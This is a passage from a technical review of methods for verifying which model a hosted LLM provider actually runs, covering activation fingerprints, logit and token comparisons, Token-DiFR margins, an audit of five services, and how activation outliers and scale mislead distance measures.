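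*Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026) instead builds the fingerprint from the 32 strongest features found by a sparse autoencoder, a separate small network that describes an activation vector as a combination of a few learned features. The fingerprint takes 224 bytes per request. Computing it added 18.5% to the running time for single requests but only 2.1% for batches of 32.

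### What activations cannot show about the text

None of these fingerprints can show that the advertised model wrote the text. In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) uses "laundering" to mean writing a reply with a cheap model and then running the advertised one over it. The activations from that run are genuine, so a better distance metric wouldn't detect the substitution.

Karvonen and colleagues' test of a provider that sampled with the wrong random seed illustrates the blind spot. The AUC for Activation-DiFR at false positive rates below 1% stayed near 0.51, whether the verifier used one token or 16. The ordinary AUC was about 0.85, which looks like partial detection, but they warn that classifiers can pick up differences between hardware set-ups instead of the change being tested, which may have happened here.

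Laundering can save the provider money even though it still has to run the correct model, because replaying a finished text takes less GPU time than generating it. If the cheap model costs a tenth as much as honest generation and replay is three to five times as fast, laundering costs about 30% to 43% as much as honest generation. Verifiers also check replies by replaying them, so speeding up replay makes laundering cheaper too.

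How much the provider saves depends on the set-up, since it also has to keep both models available. In a small one-GPU test from the work on sparse-autoencoder fingerprints, a deception that computed the commitments in parallel took 97% as long as honest service.

Laundering isn't always cheating. In speculative decoding, a common way to speed up generation, a small model drafts tokens and the large model accepts or replaces them using a rule that preserves the large model's output distribution. Song points out that the provider has done nothing wrong if every final token complies with the agreed sampling rule. The verifier therefore has to check how the provider chose the tokens rather than which model drafted them.

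*INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes training a reasoning model on replies generated by untrusted computers. Validators used TOPLOC to check the computation, and ran separate checks on the sampling and the data. They could audit a reply up to 100 times faster than a provider could generate it. They could also check only a random selection of batches, since providers didn't know in advance which batches they would choose.

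TOPLOC's fingerprints also require the provider's cooperation, according to *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of security for hosted models. Song points out that the verifier needs the model's weights and the full input text, which customers of closed models don't have.

Song's alternative is a cryptographic proof that keeps the weights secret and covers both the computation and the choice of tokens. It checks a random sample of each. By default, it allows just under half of the tokens to violate the sampling rule. Lowering both this limit and the matching limit on faulty computation to 10% raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and the work needed for the proof about 6.6-fold. For open models, a verifier can test the choice of tokens with much less computation by repeating the sampling step with the provider's random seed, as Karvonen and colleagues do in Token-DiFR.

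## Comparing logits and tokens

A customer pays for text, so it makes sense to judge a provider by its output. An edit that never changes a token may not matter to the customer. Tokens also add the least overhead as evidence, because the provider has to send them anyway. They reflect the sampling step, which activations do not, so a verifier that knows the random seed can check how the provider chose them. Logits are computed just before sampling and contain far more detail, but a full set for Llama 3.1 8B takes about 257 KB per token.

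### Measures for a single position

Suppose the verifier and an honest provider compute these logits for the next token, and every other token is too unlikely to matter:

| Token | Verifier's logit | Provider's logit | Verifier's probability | Provider's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| river | 5.000 | 4.990 | 49.14% | 48.64% |
| lake | 4.985 | 4.995 | 48.41% | 48.89% |
| sea | 2.000 | 2.010 | 2.45% | 2.47% |

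Every logit moved by 0.01, which is less than a third of the gap between neighbouring bf16 numbers near 5. Still, the verifier's most likely token is "river" and the provider's is "lake". Write p for the verifier's probabilities and q for the provider's. The common measures then give:

| Measure | How to compute it | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Top-1 agreement | Whether both sides rank the same token first | No |
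| Top-2 overlap | Number of tokens on both top-2 lists | 2 of 2 |
| Log-probability difference | Largest absolute difference between ln p and ln q | 0.010 |
| Total variation distance | Half the sum of the absolute differences between p and q | 0.005 |
| KL divergence | Sum of p · ln(p/q) over all tokens | 0.00005 |
| Cross-entropy | −ln p for the token the provider chose | 0.73 for "lake" |

Top-1 agreement fails, although the two sets of probabilities are almost identical. If no logit moves by more than ε, the top token can change only when its logit leads the second-highest by at most 2ε, because in the worst case the highest logit falls by ε and the second-highest rises by ε. Here the lead is 0.015, which is less than the 2ε of 0.02.

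In *MarginGate*, Chu, Zhou and Zhang (2026) measured how often the chosen token changes when only the batch size changes. They ran five models in bf16 with greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token. Between 0.3% and 1.3% of steps flipped, depending on the model and benchmark. On the four ordinary Llama and Qwen models, the replacement was always one of the top three candidates. On Llama 3.1 8B, an average of 1.12 tokens, including the top one, had logits within 0.5 of the highest at stable steps, compared with 2.24 at steps that flipped.

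KL divergence avoids these jumps, but it depends on which distribution comes first in the formula, and it becomes infinite if q is zero where p is not. Modular puts the trusted implementation first and adds a tiny constant to every probability. For small errors, KL divergence also grows with the square of the change in the logits, as cosine distance does. If the logits in the example had moved by 0.1 instead of 0.01, the total variation distance would be about ten times larger and the KL divergence about a hundred times larger. Modular suggests a maximum KL divergence of 0.01, which would let two tied logits move by about 0.14 each in opposite directions.

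Modular also recommends looking at both the average and the maximum over positions. A high maximum with a low average points to one bad position, whereas high values for both suggest a systematic difference.

### Why the verifier replays the provider's tokens

A single flip can make the rest of two replies incomparable. Chu and colleagues found a flip rate of 0.48% for Llama 3.1 8B on a set of mathematics problems. If flips are independent, a 500-token reply has about a 9% chance (0.9952⁵⁰⁰) of containing none, so a verifier that generated its own reply and compared the text would reject an honest provider about nine times out of ten.

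Yuan and colleagues compared each model's replies across 12 set-ups, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. With greedy decoding in bf16, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B gave diverging replies to more than 90% of the problems in MATH500, a mathematics benchmark. In fp32, its replies diverged on only 2.2% of them.

On AIME'24, a set of 30 competition problems, the same model's accuracy varied between set-ups with a standard deviation of 9 percentage points, and its reply length varied by about 9,000 tokens. Each AIME problem is worth 3.3 points. These are the extreme cases, and on MATH500 the standard deviation in accuracy was only 1 point. Nearly all the MATH500 replies diverged, so the model must often have reached the same answer with different text. Comparing final answers would reject fewer honest providers than comparing text, but it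 would also miss many edits.

The effect also appears inside the network. Chu and colleagues tracked the keys and values that the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B stores for each token. The differences between two runs stayed flat until the first token flip, when they jumped to 41 times their usual size for keys and 44 times for values because the runs were now processing different tokens.

Replaying the provider's tokens prevents this. If the provider wrote "lake", the verifier records the disagreement and computes the next position as if it had also chosen "lake". The two models are therefore compared at each position on the same preceding text. Modular's comparison script does this by feeding the tested model's tokens to the reference model.

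In a mixture-of-experts model, replay has to hold fixed the choice of subnetworks as well as the tokens. The model sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks, and a near-tie between subnetworks can flip just as a near-tie between tokens can. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) has the provider record all such choices and makes the reference model follow them. It then compares the scores behind each choice, so a provider can't hide a bad choice by recording it. The records take up to about 1 KB per token.

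Replay also adds noise, as TOPLOC's tests suggested. In *User-side Model Consistency Monitoring for Open Source Large Language Models Inference Services* (Miao and Fang, 2025), this noise affected the scores more than switching between an A100 and an H100 did.

### Comparing logits

With the tokens fixed, the verifier can compare logits directly. In *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs*, Pal, Zahran and colleagues (2026) hide three test tokens in an encrypted prompt and compare their logits with stored ones. The score is the ℓ1 distance over all three logit vectors. Changing the batch size produced a distance of at most 10.9. The smallest distances they saw were 471 after a single step of fine-tuning and 3,499 with 8-bit weights. They recommend a tolerance of 15 to 20.

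That gap is large, but the honest runs differed only in batch size. For the Llama model in these tests, the ℓ1 distance sums about 385,000 differences, so small errors add up to a large total. In the sample output of Modular's guide, two implementations of the same model differ by about 0.05 per logit. An error of that size would give an ℓ1 distance of about 19,000, far above the distance for 8-bit weights.

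Guo and colleagues convert the logits to probabilities and count how often the total variation distance exceeds 0.1. They ran 1,500 prompts and used an fp32 version of each model as the reference. The table gives the share of positions above 0.1:

| Claimed model | Honest bf16 | fp8 | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 0.017% | 1.7% | 11% (LLaMA3-8B) |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.17% | 4.8% | 28% (Qwen3-14B) |

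Even with a smaller model, most positions looked normal, so the evidence comes from the rare large distances. The honest rate was ten times higher on Qwen than on LLaMA, so a verifier needs to calibrate separately for each model.

A single request often contains too few of these large distances for a firm decision. With a tolerance meant to reject fewer than one honest request in 100,000, Guo and colleagues detected 1.3% to 10.3% of requests run in fp8, depending on the model and dataset, and 42% to 99% of requests run on a smaller model. They had only thousands of honest requests, so they estimated the false positive rate by fitting a curve to the most extreme ones. Their approach relies on auditing thousands of requests, so even a 1% detection rate is useful against a provider that cheats often.

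### LOGIC: comparing the top 20 log-probabilities

Full logits are expensive to send, but the provider can send just the leading candidates. Singh (2025), in *LOGIC*, describes a check that Inference.net designed for its network of independently owned GPUs:

1. For every new token, the provider lists the k = 20 most likely candidates with their log-probabilities, rounded to 0.001. After compression, each list takes 25 to 31 bytes.
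2. The verifier picks ten random positions in the reply and recomputes the lists there.
3. At each position, it keeps the m candidates that appear on both lists. It also records the Jaccard similarity, m/(2k − m), which is the number of shared candidates divided by the number of distinct ones. If 18 of 20 match, the similarity is 18/22, or 0.82.
4. It puts all the provider's log-probabilities for shared candidates into one set and its own into another. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test finds the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the two sets and converts it to a p-value. The provider passes if the p-value is at least 0.95.

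A 500-token reply needs about 13 to 16 KB, compared with 4 KB for TOPLOC, but the provider doesn't have to modify its software because common serving programs can already return log-probabilities.

Singh tested the method on 10,000 prompts with Llama 3.2 3B, using lists of 10 candidates instead of 20. Honest providers with an H100 or an RTX 4090 had p-values above 0.999. The p-value was about 0.15 for fp8 weights and 0.006 for a model with one billion weights. The method separated honest from dishonest providers perfectly.

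The p-value doesn't have its usual meaning here, because two independent samples from the same distribution give a p-value below 0.95 about 95% of the time. Honest providers pass because the two sets are nearly copies of each other. The limit of 0.95 is therefore another tolerance, and the verifier has to measure the limit's false positive rate on honest runs.

Combining the log-probabilities also discards information. If a provider swapped the values for "river" and "lake", the combined set would stay the same, so the test would not detect the swap. Singh also tracks the correlation between matching pairs, which the swap would lower, but the acceptance rule uses only the p-value. Since the verifier already has the pairs, it could measure the difference within each one.

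LOGIC checks positions in the reply because a provider might read the prompt with the right model and then write the reply with a cheaper one. The check works if the provider reports the cheaper model's log-probabilities. But Karvonen and colleagues point out that LOGIC, like TOPLOC, can't verify sampling, so laundering would defeat it.

### Cross-entropy, and how to fool it

If the provider sends only tokens, the verifier can still calculate the cross-entropy of each one from its own probabilities. In the first example, "river" scores 0.71, "lake" 0.73 and "sea" 3.71. An honest provider will sometimes pick "sea", so a single high score doesn't prove cheating, and the verifier has to average over many tokens. On Llama 3.1 8B, Karvonen and colleagues found a mean cross-entropy of 0.50 for honest runs and 0.56 for runs with 4-bit weights.

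Comparing mean cross-entropy doesn't require a shared random seed, but the mean also depends on the text. A list of consecutive numbers has a lower cross-entropy than a list of random ones, even if the provider samples both correctly. Detecting quantization with cross-entropy takes roughly five to ten times as many tokens as with Token-DiFR.

A dishonest provider can also control the mean cross-entropy through the sampling temperature. Lowering the temperature makes the model favor likely tokens more strongly, which reduces the cross-entropy. When Karvonen and colleagues lowered the 4-bit model's temperature from 1 to 0.89, its mean fell from 0.56 to 0.46, and detection dropped to near chance. Rejecting unusually low means wouldn't solve the problem, because a temperature between 0.89 and 1 would presumably match an honest provider's mean.

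### Token-DiFR

Token-DiFR prevents this trick by making the random choice repeatable. The provider and verifier agree on the model, the sampling settings and a random seed, and then:

1. The seed gives every token i in the vocabulary a noise value gᵢ = −ln(−ln uᵢ), where uᵢ is a random number between 0 and 1. This is called Gumbel noise, and each position gets a new set.
2. The provider applies the agreed filters. Top-k filtering keeps the k most likely tokens, and top-p filtering keeps the smallest group of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.
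3. It adds T · gᵢ to each remaining logit, where T is the temperature, and chooses the token with the highest total. Over many seeds, this Gumbel-max method picks each token exactly as often as ordinary sampling would.
4. The verifier replays the provider's text and adds the same noise to its own logits ℓ. Let t̂ be the token it would have chosen and t* the token the provider reported. The score, called the margin, is

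δ = (ℓ[t̂] + T · g[t̂]) − (ℓ[t*] + T · g[t*]).

5. The verifier clips the margin at a maximum, Δ, and uses min(δ, Δ). If its own filters would have excluded the provider's token, δ is infinite and the clipped score is Δ.

Here is one position at temperature 1:

| Token | Verifier's logit | Noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| river | 3.00 | 0.20 | 3.20 |
| lake | 2.60 | 0.55 | 3.15 |
| sea | 1.00 | 1.10 | 2.10 |

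The verifier would have chosen "river". The margin is 0 if the provider also reports "river", 0.05 if it reports "lake", and 1.10 if it reports "sea". With Δ = 1, the margin for "sea" would count as 1.

The verifier can use the margin to infer a minimum difference between its own logits and the provider's, which it has never seen. Both sides used the same noise, so a provider that followed the sampling rule could have chosen "lake" only if its logits for "lake" and "river" had shifted relative to each other by at least 0.05. Rounding could easily cause a shift of that size. Choosing "sea" would require a relative shift of at least 1.10, so at least one of the two logits must have moved by 0.55 or more.

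Clipping keeps a few huge margins from dominating the mean. Karvonen and colleagues set Δ at a high percentile of the finite margins in honest runs, and found that the 99.9th percentile generally worked well for detecting quantization. A good choice of Δ could cut the number of tokens needed by a factor of more than five.

The sampling method affects how often honest runs disagree. The main alternative, inverse-CDF sampling, draws one random number and goes through the vocabulary in order, adding up probabilities until the sum exceeds it. Tiny differences on many unlikely tokens can then add up and change which likely token the number lands on. *Gumbel Substitution* (2026) compares the two methods at positions where the choice is random:

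| Run | Inverse-CDF disagreements | Gumbel-max disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Honest bf16 | 3.73% | 1.55% |
| fp8 weights | 8.06% | 3.88% |

Gumbel-max lowers both rates and slightly increases the ratio between them, from 2.2 to 2.5. If a sampling method leaves the probabilities unchanged, the rate at which the two sides disagree can't be lower than the total variation distance between their distributions. With Gumbel-max, the disagreement rate was 1.2 to 1.9 times this minimum.

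At temperature zero, the noise disappears and the margin is the gap between the top logit and the logit of the provider's token. Miao and Fang had already used this gap for greedy decoding. They convert each gap to e^(−gap), multiply the results over every window of ten consecutive tokens, and use the lowest product as the reply's score. For honest runs of Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B on an A100 or H100, about 70% of replies scored above 0.99 and nearly all above 0.9.

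Miao and Fang also shrink gaps that occur late in a reply, because they expect rounding errors to build up. By token 400, they divide the gap by 20. That seems generous, since Chu and colleagues found no measurable build-up before the first flip, and TOPLOC's tests showed only moderate growth. It also lets a dishonest provider deviate further late in a long reply.

At temperatures above zero, Token-DiFR requires the provider to accept a seed from the customer and reveal its sampling code. The serving program vLLM already accepts seeds, and its code is public. Karvonen and colleagues have not tested Token-DiFR with speculative decoding, but they suggest that the provider record whether the large model accepted each drafted token, replaced it, or added one of its own, so that the verifier can repeat the same kind of choice.

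### What a margin adds to a match

With a shared seed, the verifier could simply count the tokens that match. These results for Llama 3.1 8B show what that would leave out:

| Provider's set-up | Matching tokens | 99.9th percentile of finite margins | Tokens the verifier's filters exclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 99% | 0.12 | 0.04% |
| fp8 key-value cache | 97% | 1.11 | 0.29% |
| 4-bit weights | 92% | 2.69 | 0.92% |
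| Wrong seed | 76% | 8.02 | 0.04% |

Qwen3-8B had the same match rates for the first three set-ups. Even with the wrong seed, 76% of tokens matched, because at many positions one token is so likely that the noise rarely changes which token is picked. Most matches are therefore weak evidence that the provider did everything correctly.

A match count treats all mismatches alike, so it discards the information in their margins. In the worked example, "lake" and "sea" would each count as one mismatch. In the honest runs, about 1 token in 100 differed, but only about 1 in 1,000 had a margin above 0.12. An fp8 cache lowered the match rate by only two percentage points but raised the 99.9th percentile of the margins ninefold.

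The margin can also be used to detect the temperature trick. Lowering the 4-bit model's temperature to 0.89 improved its cross-entropy but raised the 99.9th percentile of its margins from 2.69 to 3.12, because the provider's token choices differed further from those determined by the shared seed.

### How many tokens the verifier needs

Karvonen and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B on 2,000 prompts each from a chat dataset. They generated up to 512 tokens per reply, at temperature 1 with top-k of 50 and top-p of 0.95. They report about a million output tokens per configuration, although their tables list between 380,000 and 810,000. They trained a simple classifier on average scores from half of the tokens and tested it on the other half.

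Qwen3-30B-A3B was the hardest of the three. For each edit, the table gives the ordinary AUC first and then the AUC that counts only false positive rates below 1%:

| Tokens | 4-bit weights | fp8 key-value cache |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.707 / 0.547 | 0.593 / 0.511 |
| 100 | 0.978 / 0.792 | 0.832 / 0.537 |
| 300 | 0.999 / 0.977 | 0.922 / 0.587 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 / 1.000 | 0.979 / 0.718 |
| 3,000 | 1.000 / 1.000 | 0.998 / 0.930 |
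| 10,000 | 1.000 / 1.000 | 1.000 / 1.000 |

The ordinary AUC for detecting 4-bit weights passes 0.999 at 300 tokens, about the length of a short reply. The AUC restricted to low false positive rates is 0.977 at 300 tokens, and near-perfect detection by that measure takes about 1,000. Detecting the fp8 cache takes several thousand tokens. On the two smaller models, detection typically takes 100 to 500 tokens for 4-bit weights and 1,000 to 5,000 for the cache.

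Activation-DiFR needed only 4 and about 16 tokens for the same two edits. But a provider that serves thousands of customers produces thousands of tokens every second, so the number needed is rarely a problem if the same fault affects every reply. It's a bigger problem when a customer wants to check one reply, because a check over 10,000 tokens covers about 20 replies of 500 tokens and doesn't show which was wrong.

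### An audit of five public services

Karvonen and colleagues also tested Token-DiFR on five companies that sell access to Llama 3.1 8B. In November 2025, they sent each service the same 2,000 prompts at temperature zero, so that no shared seed was needed, and collected about 500,000 tokens from each. They ran the replies through their own bf16 copy of the model and compared the average margins with those of four local set-ups: bf16, fp8 weights, an fp8 cache and 4-bit weights.

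Groq scored between the bf16 and fp8-cache set-ups, which fits its advertised near-bf16 service. SiliconFlow, which advertised fp8, scored close to the fp8 set-up. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra scored higher.

A high score could come from a different prompt rather than a worse model. Before a model reads a customer's message, the service inserts the message into a chat template, which adds markers and often a standard instruction. Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older template with an older instruction, so the verifier replayed their replies after a slightly different prompt, which can shift the logits at every position. Karvonen and colleagues think this probably explains much of the difference for those two services, but they didn't separate it from other causes. Replaying the replies with the older template could show how much the mismatch raised the scores.

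A dishonest provider could also pass this kind of audit by running the right model only for requests at temperature zero. Most customers use higher temperatures, and checking those requests with Token-DiFR requires a shared seed.

Tests that need only the returned text and no seed have to allow for differences in set-up as well. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites an earlier audit in which a third of the Llama services deviated from the reference weights. Honest providers don't all serve a model in the same way, so *API-TAIL* (2026) sets its tolerance using many legitimate configurations. Its test takes 200 requests and costs less than $0.16 in fees. The false alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 honest services. When a provider secretly used another model for 10% of requests, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings.

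## How outliers and differences of scale mislead each measure

In most language models, a few activations are hundreds or thousands of times larger than the rest. ℓ2 norms and cosine similarity depend mainly on those few, so they may barely change when the other activations are edited. Relative errors and ulp counts give small activations as much weight as large ones, but they can become huge when an activation is close to zero. Which problem is worse depends on how large the outliers are and how much they vary between honest runs.

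### How large the outliers are

While compressing models to 8 bits per number, Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022, *LLM.int8()*) found that some dimensions (fixed positions in the activation vector, also called channels) held values up to 20 times larger than the others. In models with about 6.7 billion weights, these outliers appeared in every layer and at 75% of token positions, but in only six dimensions. Setting those six dimensions to zero raised perplexity by 600–1,000%, compared with about 0.1% for zeroing the same number of random dimensions.

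Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found rarer and much larger outliers. In one layer of LLaMA2-7B, the largest activation was 2,622 and the median was 0.2. The peak was 7,100 in Mixtral-8x7B and above 15,000 in LLaMA2-70B. The paper calls an activation massive if it exceeds 100 and is at least roughly 1,000 times the median. In LLaMA2-7B, at most four of about 40,000 activations were massive, always in the same two dimensions, at the first token and the first full stop or line break. Neither dimension met Dettmers and colleagues' definition of an outlier dimension.

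An outlier dimension has large values for most tokens, so it distorts nearly every comparison. Massive activations distort a comparison of the whole prompt, but may be absent when a verifier compares later tokens one at a time.

Recent models vary enormously. Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, ran 27 models on the same 5,000 texts. The first two number columns below are their measurements, and the last is the gap between neighbouring bf16 numbers at the size of the peak:

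| Model | Largest activation | Median in the same vector | One bf16 step at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 132 | 0.72 | 1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1,512 | 0.58 | 8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13,248 | 5.0 | 64 |
| Qwen3-32B | 35,328 | 12.4 | 256 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 696,320 | 31.2 | 4,096 |

In Gemma-3-27B, rounding the largest activation up instead of down changes it by 4,096. Changing 10,000 ordinary activations by 31 each would produce a smaller ℓ2 distance, about 3,100.

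Peak size depends more on the model family than on the number of weights. Peaks rose from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 and then fell sharply in Qwen3.5. In two comparisons at similar total size, mixture-of-experts models had peaks 14 and 23 times lower than ordinary ones. Gemma-3-4B reached 245,760, far above the largest number fp16 can represent, which is consistent with the overflow Khatri saw in that model.

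Of the 24 models in Chen and colleagues' main analysis, 20 met Sun and colleagues' definition of massive activations. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) slightly overstates the pattern by describing activations hundreds or thousands of times the typical size in every model examined so far. The peak that Chen and colleagues list for Qwen3.5-0.8B is only about 55 times the median of its vector. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) also reports massive activations in models that combine ordinary attention with a linear form that needs less compute.

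The size of the outliers also depends on the layer. In LLaMA2-7B, massive activations appear in layer 2, stay almost constant until layer 30, and then shrink. TOPLOC and Activation-DiFR both use last-layer activations, so they probably avoid the largest outliers. A verifier that checks middle layers must handle the outliers at full size.

Massive activations probably also make the noise between honest runs less regular. Near 2,622, neighbouring bf16 numbers are 16 apart, so a layer that adds less than 8 usually leaves the stored value unchanged. Two honest runs may therefore agree exactly on this entry most of the time and occasionally differ by 16, and a short calibration can miss these rare differences.

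### One example through every measure

Suppose the verifier computes five activations, and compares them with those of an honest provider and of a provider that edited the model:

| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier | 200 | 1.5 | −0.75 | 0.5 | 2⁻¹⁰ |
| Honest run | 201 | 1.5 | −0.75 | 0.5 | −2⁻¹⁰ |
| Edited run | 200 | 1.0 | −0.25 | 0.5 | 2⁻¹⁰ |

All of these values are exactly representable in bf16. In the honest run, the outlier moved by one rounding step, and the last entry, the remainder after larger numbers nearly cancelled, changed sign. The edit moved two ordinary activations by 0.5 each, which is a third of the first value and two thirds of the second.

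A useful measure should give the edited run the higher score:

| Measure | Honest run | Edited run | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 norm | 1.002 | 1.000 | Honest |
| ℓ2 norm | 1.00 | 0.71 | Honest |
| ℓ∞ norm | 1 | 0.5 | Honest |
| Relative ℓ2 error | 0.0050 | 0.0035 | Honest |
| Largest relative error | 2 | 0.67 | Honest |
| Largest ulp count | 29,952 | 192 | Honest |
| Cosine distance | 0.000000001 | 0.000006 | Edited |
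| Mantissa difference, largest entry | 1 | 0 | Honest |
| Mean mantissa difference, two largest entries | 0.5 | 32 | Edited |
| Mixed rule, atol = rtol = 0.01 | accepts | rejects | – |

The norms fail because of the first entry, where one rounding step is larger than either change the edit made. Dividing by the length of the verifier's vector doesn't help, because that scales both scores by the same factor. A random projection has the same problem on average, because it approximately preserves ℓ2 distances. The largest relative error and the ulp count fail because of the last entry, where a change of 0.002 crosses zero.

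The mixed rule works because its relative part allows an error of about 2 at the first entry and its absolute part allows 0.01 at the last, while the rule allows only 0.025 and 0.0175 at the two edited entries. With rtol at 0.01, any atol between about 0.002 and 0.49 classifies both runs correctly. PyTorch's default for bf16 rejects the honest run because it allows an error of only 0.000026 at the last entry.

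The two mantissa rows use TOPLOC's comparison with a much smaller fingerprint. If the fingerprint holds only the largest entry, the edited run matches perfectly. Adding the second-largest entry reveals the change from 1.5 to 1.0. The exponents are the same but the mantissas differ by 64, so the mean difference over the two entries is 32, well above TOPLOC's tolerance of 10. A few outliers can't fill a 128-entry fingerprint of a single token, but if the fingerprint covers 32 tokens, four dimensions that are large at every token could take up all 128 places.

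### Why cosine similarity hardly moves

Cosine distance ranks the two runs correctly, with a score about 6,000 times higher for the edited run. But the edited run would still pass almost any tolerance in use. Modular recommends a cosine distance of at most 0.001 for logits, and both runs are well below that. A provider could even reverse the signs of the last four activations in this vector, and the distance would be only 0.00015.

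The outlier makes the vector about 200 units long, while the other four entries together have a length of 1.75. A tolerance of 0.001 allows a perpendicular change of about 4.5% of the vector's length, or 9 units, which is more than enough to replace the other four entries.

A lower tolerance helps only up to a point. According to *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (2026), rounding noise changes the fifth decimal of a cosine similarity on one accelerator and the fourth decimal between two accelerators. In Modular's sample output, two implementations of the same model differ by cosine distances of 0.00012 to 0.00020. A verifier could therefore often use a tolerance several times stricter than 0.001, but even 0.0001 would accept the edited run. To catch it, the verifier would have to calibrate on this kind of vector, for which the noise between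 honest runs is far smaller.

A lemma in *Activation Quantization of Vision Encoders Needs Prefixing Registers* (2025) gives the general rule. If two vectors share one entry and that entry grows, their cosine similarity approaches 1 whatever the other entries are. Say the shared entry is C and the remaining entries form perpendicular vectors of length s. The cosine distance is then

s² / (C² + s²).

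If the outlier C is 2,622, as in LLaMA2-7B, and the other 4,095 entries have a typical size of 0.5, then the norm s of those entries is about 32 and the cosine distance is 0.00015. Two activation vectors that share only one outlier could therefore pass a tolerance of 0.001.

Real models can come close to this. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026) found that the average cosine similarity between a model's representations of different inputs ranged from 0.491 for Mistral 7B to 0.997 for Gemma-3 1B. Under Huawei's suggested limit of 0.99, a typical pair of different inputs to the Gemma model would count as a match.

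Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, traced the effect to individual dimensions. The cosine of two vectors is a sum with one term per dimension, so they could calculate each dimension's contribution. In two late layers of the language model XLNet, a single dimension accounted for at least 99% of the average similarity between random tokens. In the final layer, the top dimension averaged 180, while the others averaged about zero with a standard deviation of 0.77.

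They then removed the top dimension from XLNet's final layer and recalculated the similarities. The new values explained only 2.8% of the variation in the old ones. For Word2Vec, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector, the figure was 99.8%. Euclidean distance led to similar conclusions.

When Timkey and van Schijndel set these dominant dimensions to zero in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, the next-token probabilities barely changed. A verifier that relies on cosine similarity in such a layer is therefore mostly checking values that hardly affect the output.

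Outliers can affect a model's accuracy. When Sun and colleagues set four massive activations to zero in layer 2 of LLaMA2-7B, its average accuracy on five benchmarks fell from 69% to 37%. When they replaced the four values with their averages over many texts, accuracy didn't fall. Accuracy therefore depends on the outliers being present in that layer, but their exact values carry almost no information about the text.

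### What to divide by when comparing weights

Differences of scale can make errors in trained weights look negligible even without outliers. Suppose a model's weights have an ℓ2 norm of 100 and one training step moves them by 0.01. If the provider skips the step, the error relative to the weights is only 0.0001. *SciCheck* measures the error relative to the update instead, which gives 1.

For a single step, the choice of denominator doesn't affect how well the score separates honest runs from edited ones, because it rescales every score equally. It matters once the verifier applies one tolerance to many steps. Suppose the learning rate falls a hundredfold during training, and honest runs always differ by 1% of the update:

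| | Early step | Late step |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the update | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| Honest error ÷ weight norm | 0.00001 | 0.0000001 |
| Skipped step ÷ weight norm | 0.001 | 0.00001 |
| Honest error ÷ update | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Skipped step ÷ update | 1 | 1 |

A verifier that divides the weight difference by the weight norm needs a tolerance of at least 0.00001 to accept the early step when it was run honestly, but that tolerance also lets a provider skip the late step and pass. If the verifier divides by the norm of the update instead, one tolerance works throughout training.

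Dividing by the norm of the update fails when updates become very small, because rounding noise doesn't shrink with them. Suppose the model has 100 million weights of about 0.01 each. Storing them in fp32 adds an error of a few millionths to the norm of the difference. This is negligible for an update with a norm of 0.01, but it is roughly a third of an update with a norm of 0.00001. The verifier can set a minimum denominator, or compare longer segments so that the weights move further.

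The storage format sets a similar limit. In bf16, neighbouring numbers near 0.01 are 0.00006 apart, but the step of length 0.01 moves each of the 100 million weights by only about 0.000001. If the provider trains in fp32 but saves its checkpoints in bf16, about 98% of the saved weights won't change, and the rest will move to the next bf16 number. The verifier should therefore ask for the fp32 weights.

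Su and colleagues compare gradients partly because, they argue, clipping, scaling and other operations that turn a gradient into an update can shrink the trace of an edit in the weights. A constant learning rate alone can't explain this, since it shrinks honest noise just as much. But clipping can erase a difference completely. If the training code limits gradients to a length of 1, gradients of length 5 and 50 in the same direction produce the same update.

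Comparing gradients still requires recalibrating the limits during training. Su and colleagues found that gradient differences from honest work are usually largest early in training and then decrease. Limits based on the first steps therefore rarely reject honest work later, but they let a dishonest provider deviate more than fresh limits would.

### Offsets and rescaling in logits

Adding the same number to every logit changes the norms but not the probabilities, which depend only on the differences between logits. Adding 0.0001 to each logit of Llama 3.1 8B would raise Pal and colleagues' ℓ1 distance by about 38, above their tolerance of 15 to 20. Honest noise can produce a small offset like this, because a shift in the last layer's activations affects all the logits together.

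A large shared offset also hides errors from cosine similarity, much as an outlier does. Take these two sets of logits:

| | Token A | Token B | Token C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier's logits | 102 | 101 | 100 |
| Provider's logits | 100 | 101 | 102 |
| Verifier's probabilities | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| Provider's probabilities | 9% | 24% | 67% |

The provider has reversed the order of the tokens, yet the cosine distance is only 0.00013, which is within Modular's tolerance. Subtracting each vector's mean first gives (1, 0, −1) and (−1, 0, 1), whose cosine distance is 2, the maximum. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) found the same weakness in a test of how well different scores match neurons to concepts. Adding 1 to every activation ruined the results for cosine similarity but did not affect the other measures. The paper recommends Pearson correlation, which equals cosine similarity after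 subtracting the means.

The offset also makes the mixed rule too lenient, because it increases the relative tolerance. With rtol at 0.01, that tolerance is 0.02 for a logit of 2 and 1.02 for a logit of 102.

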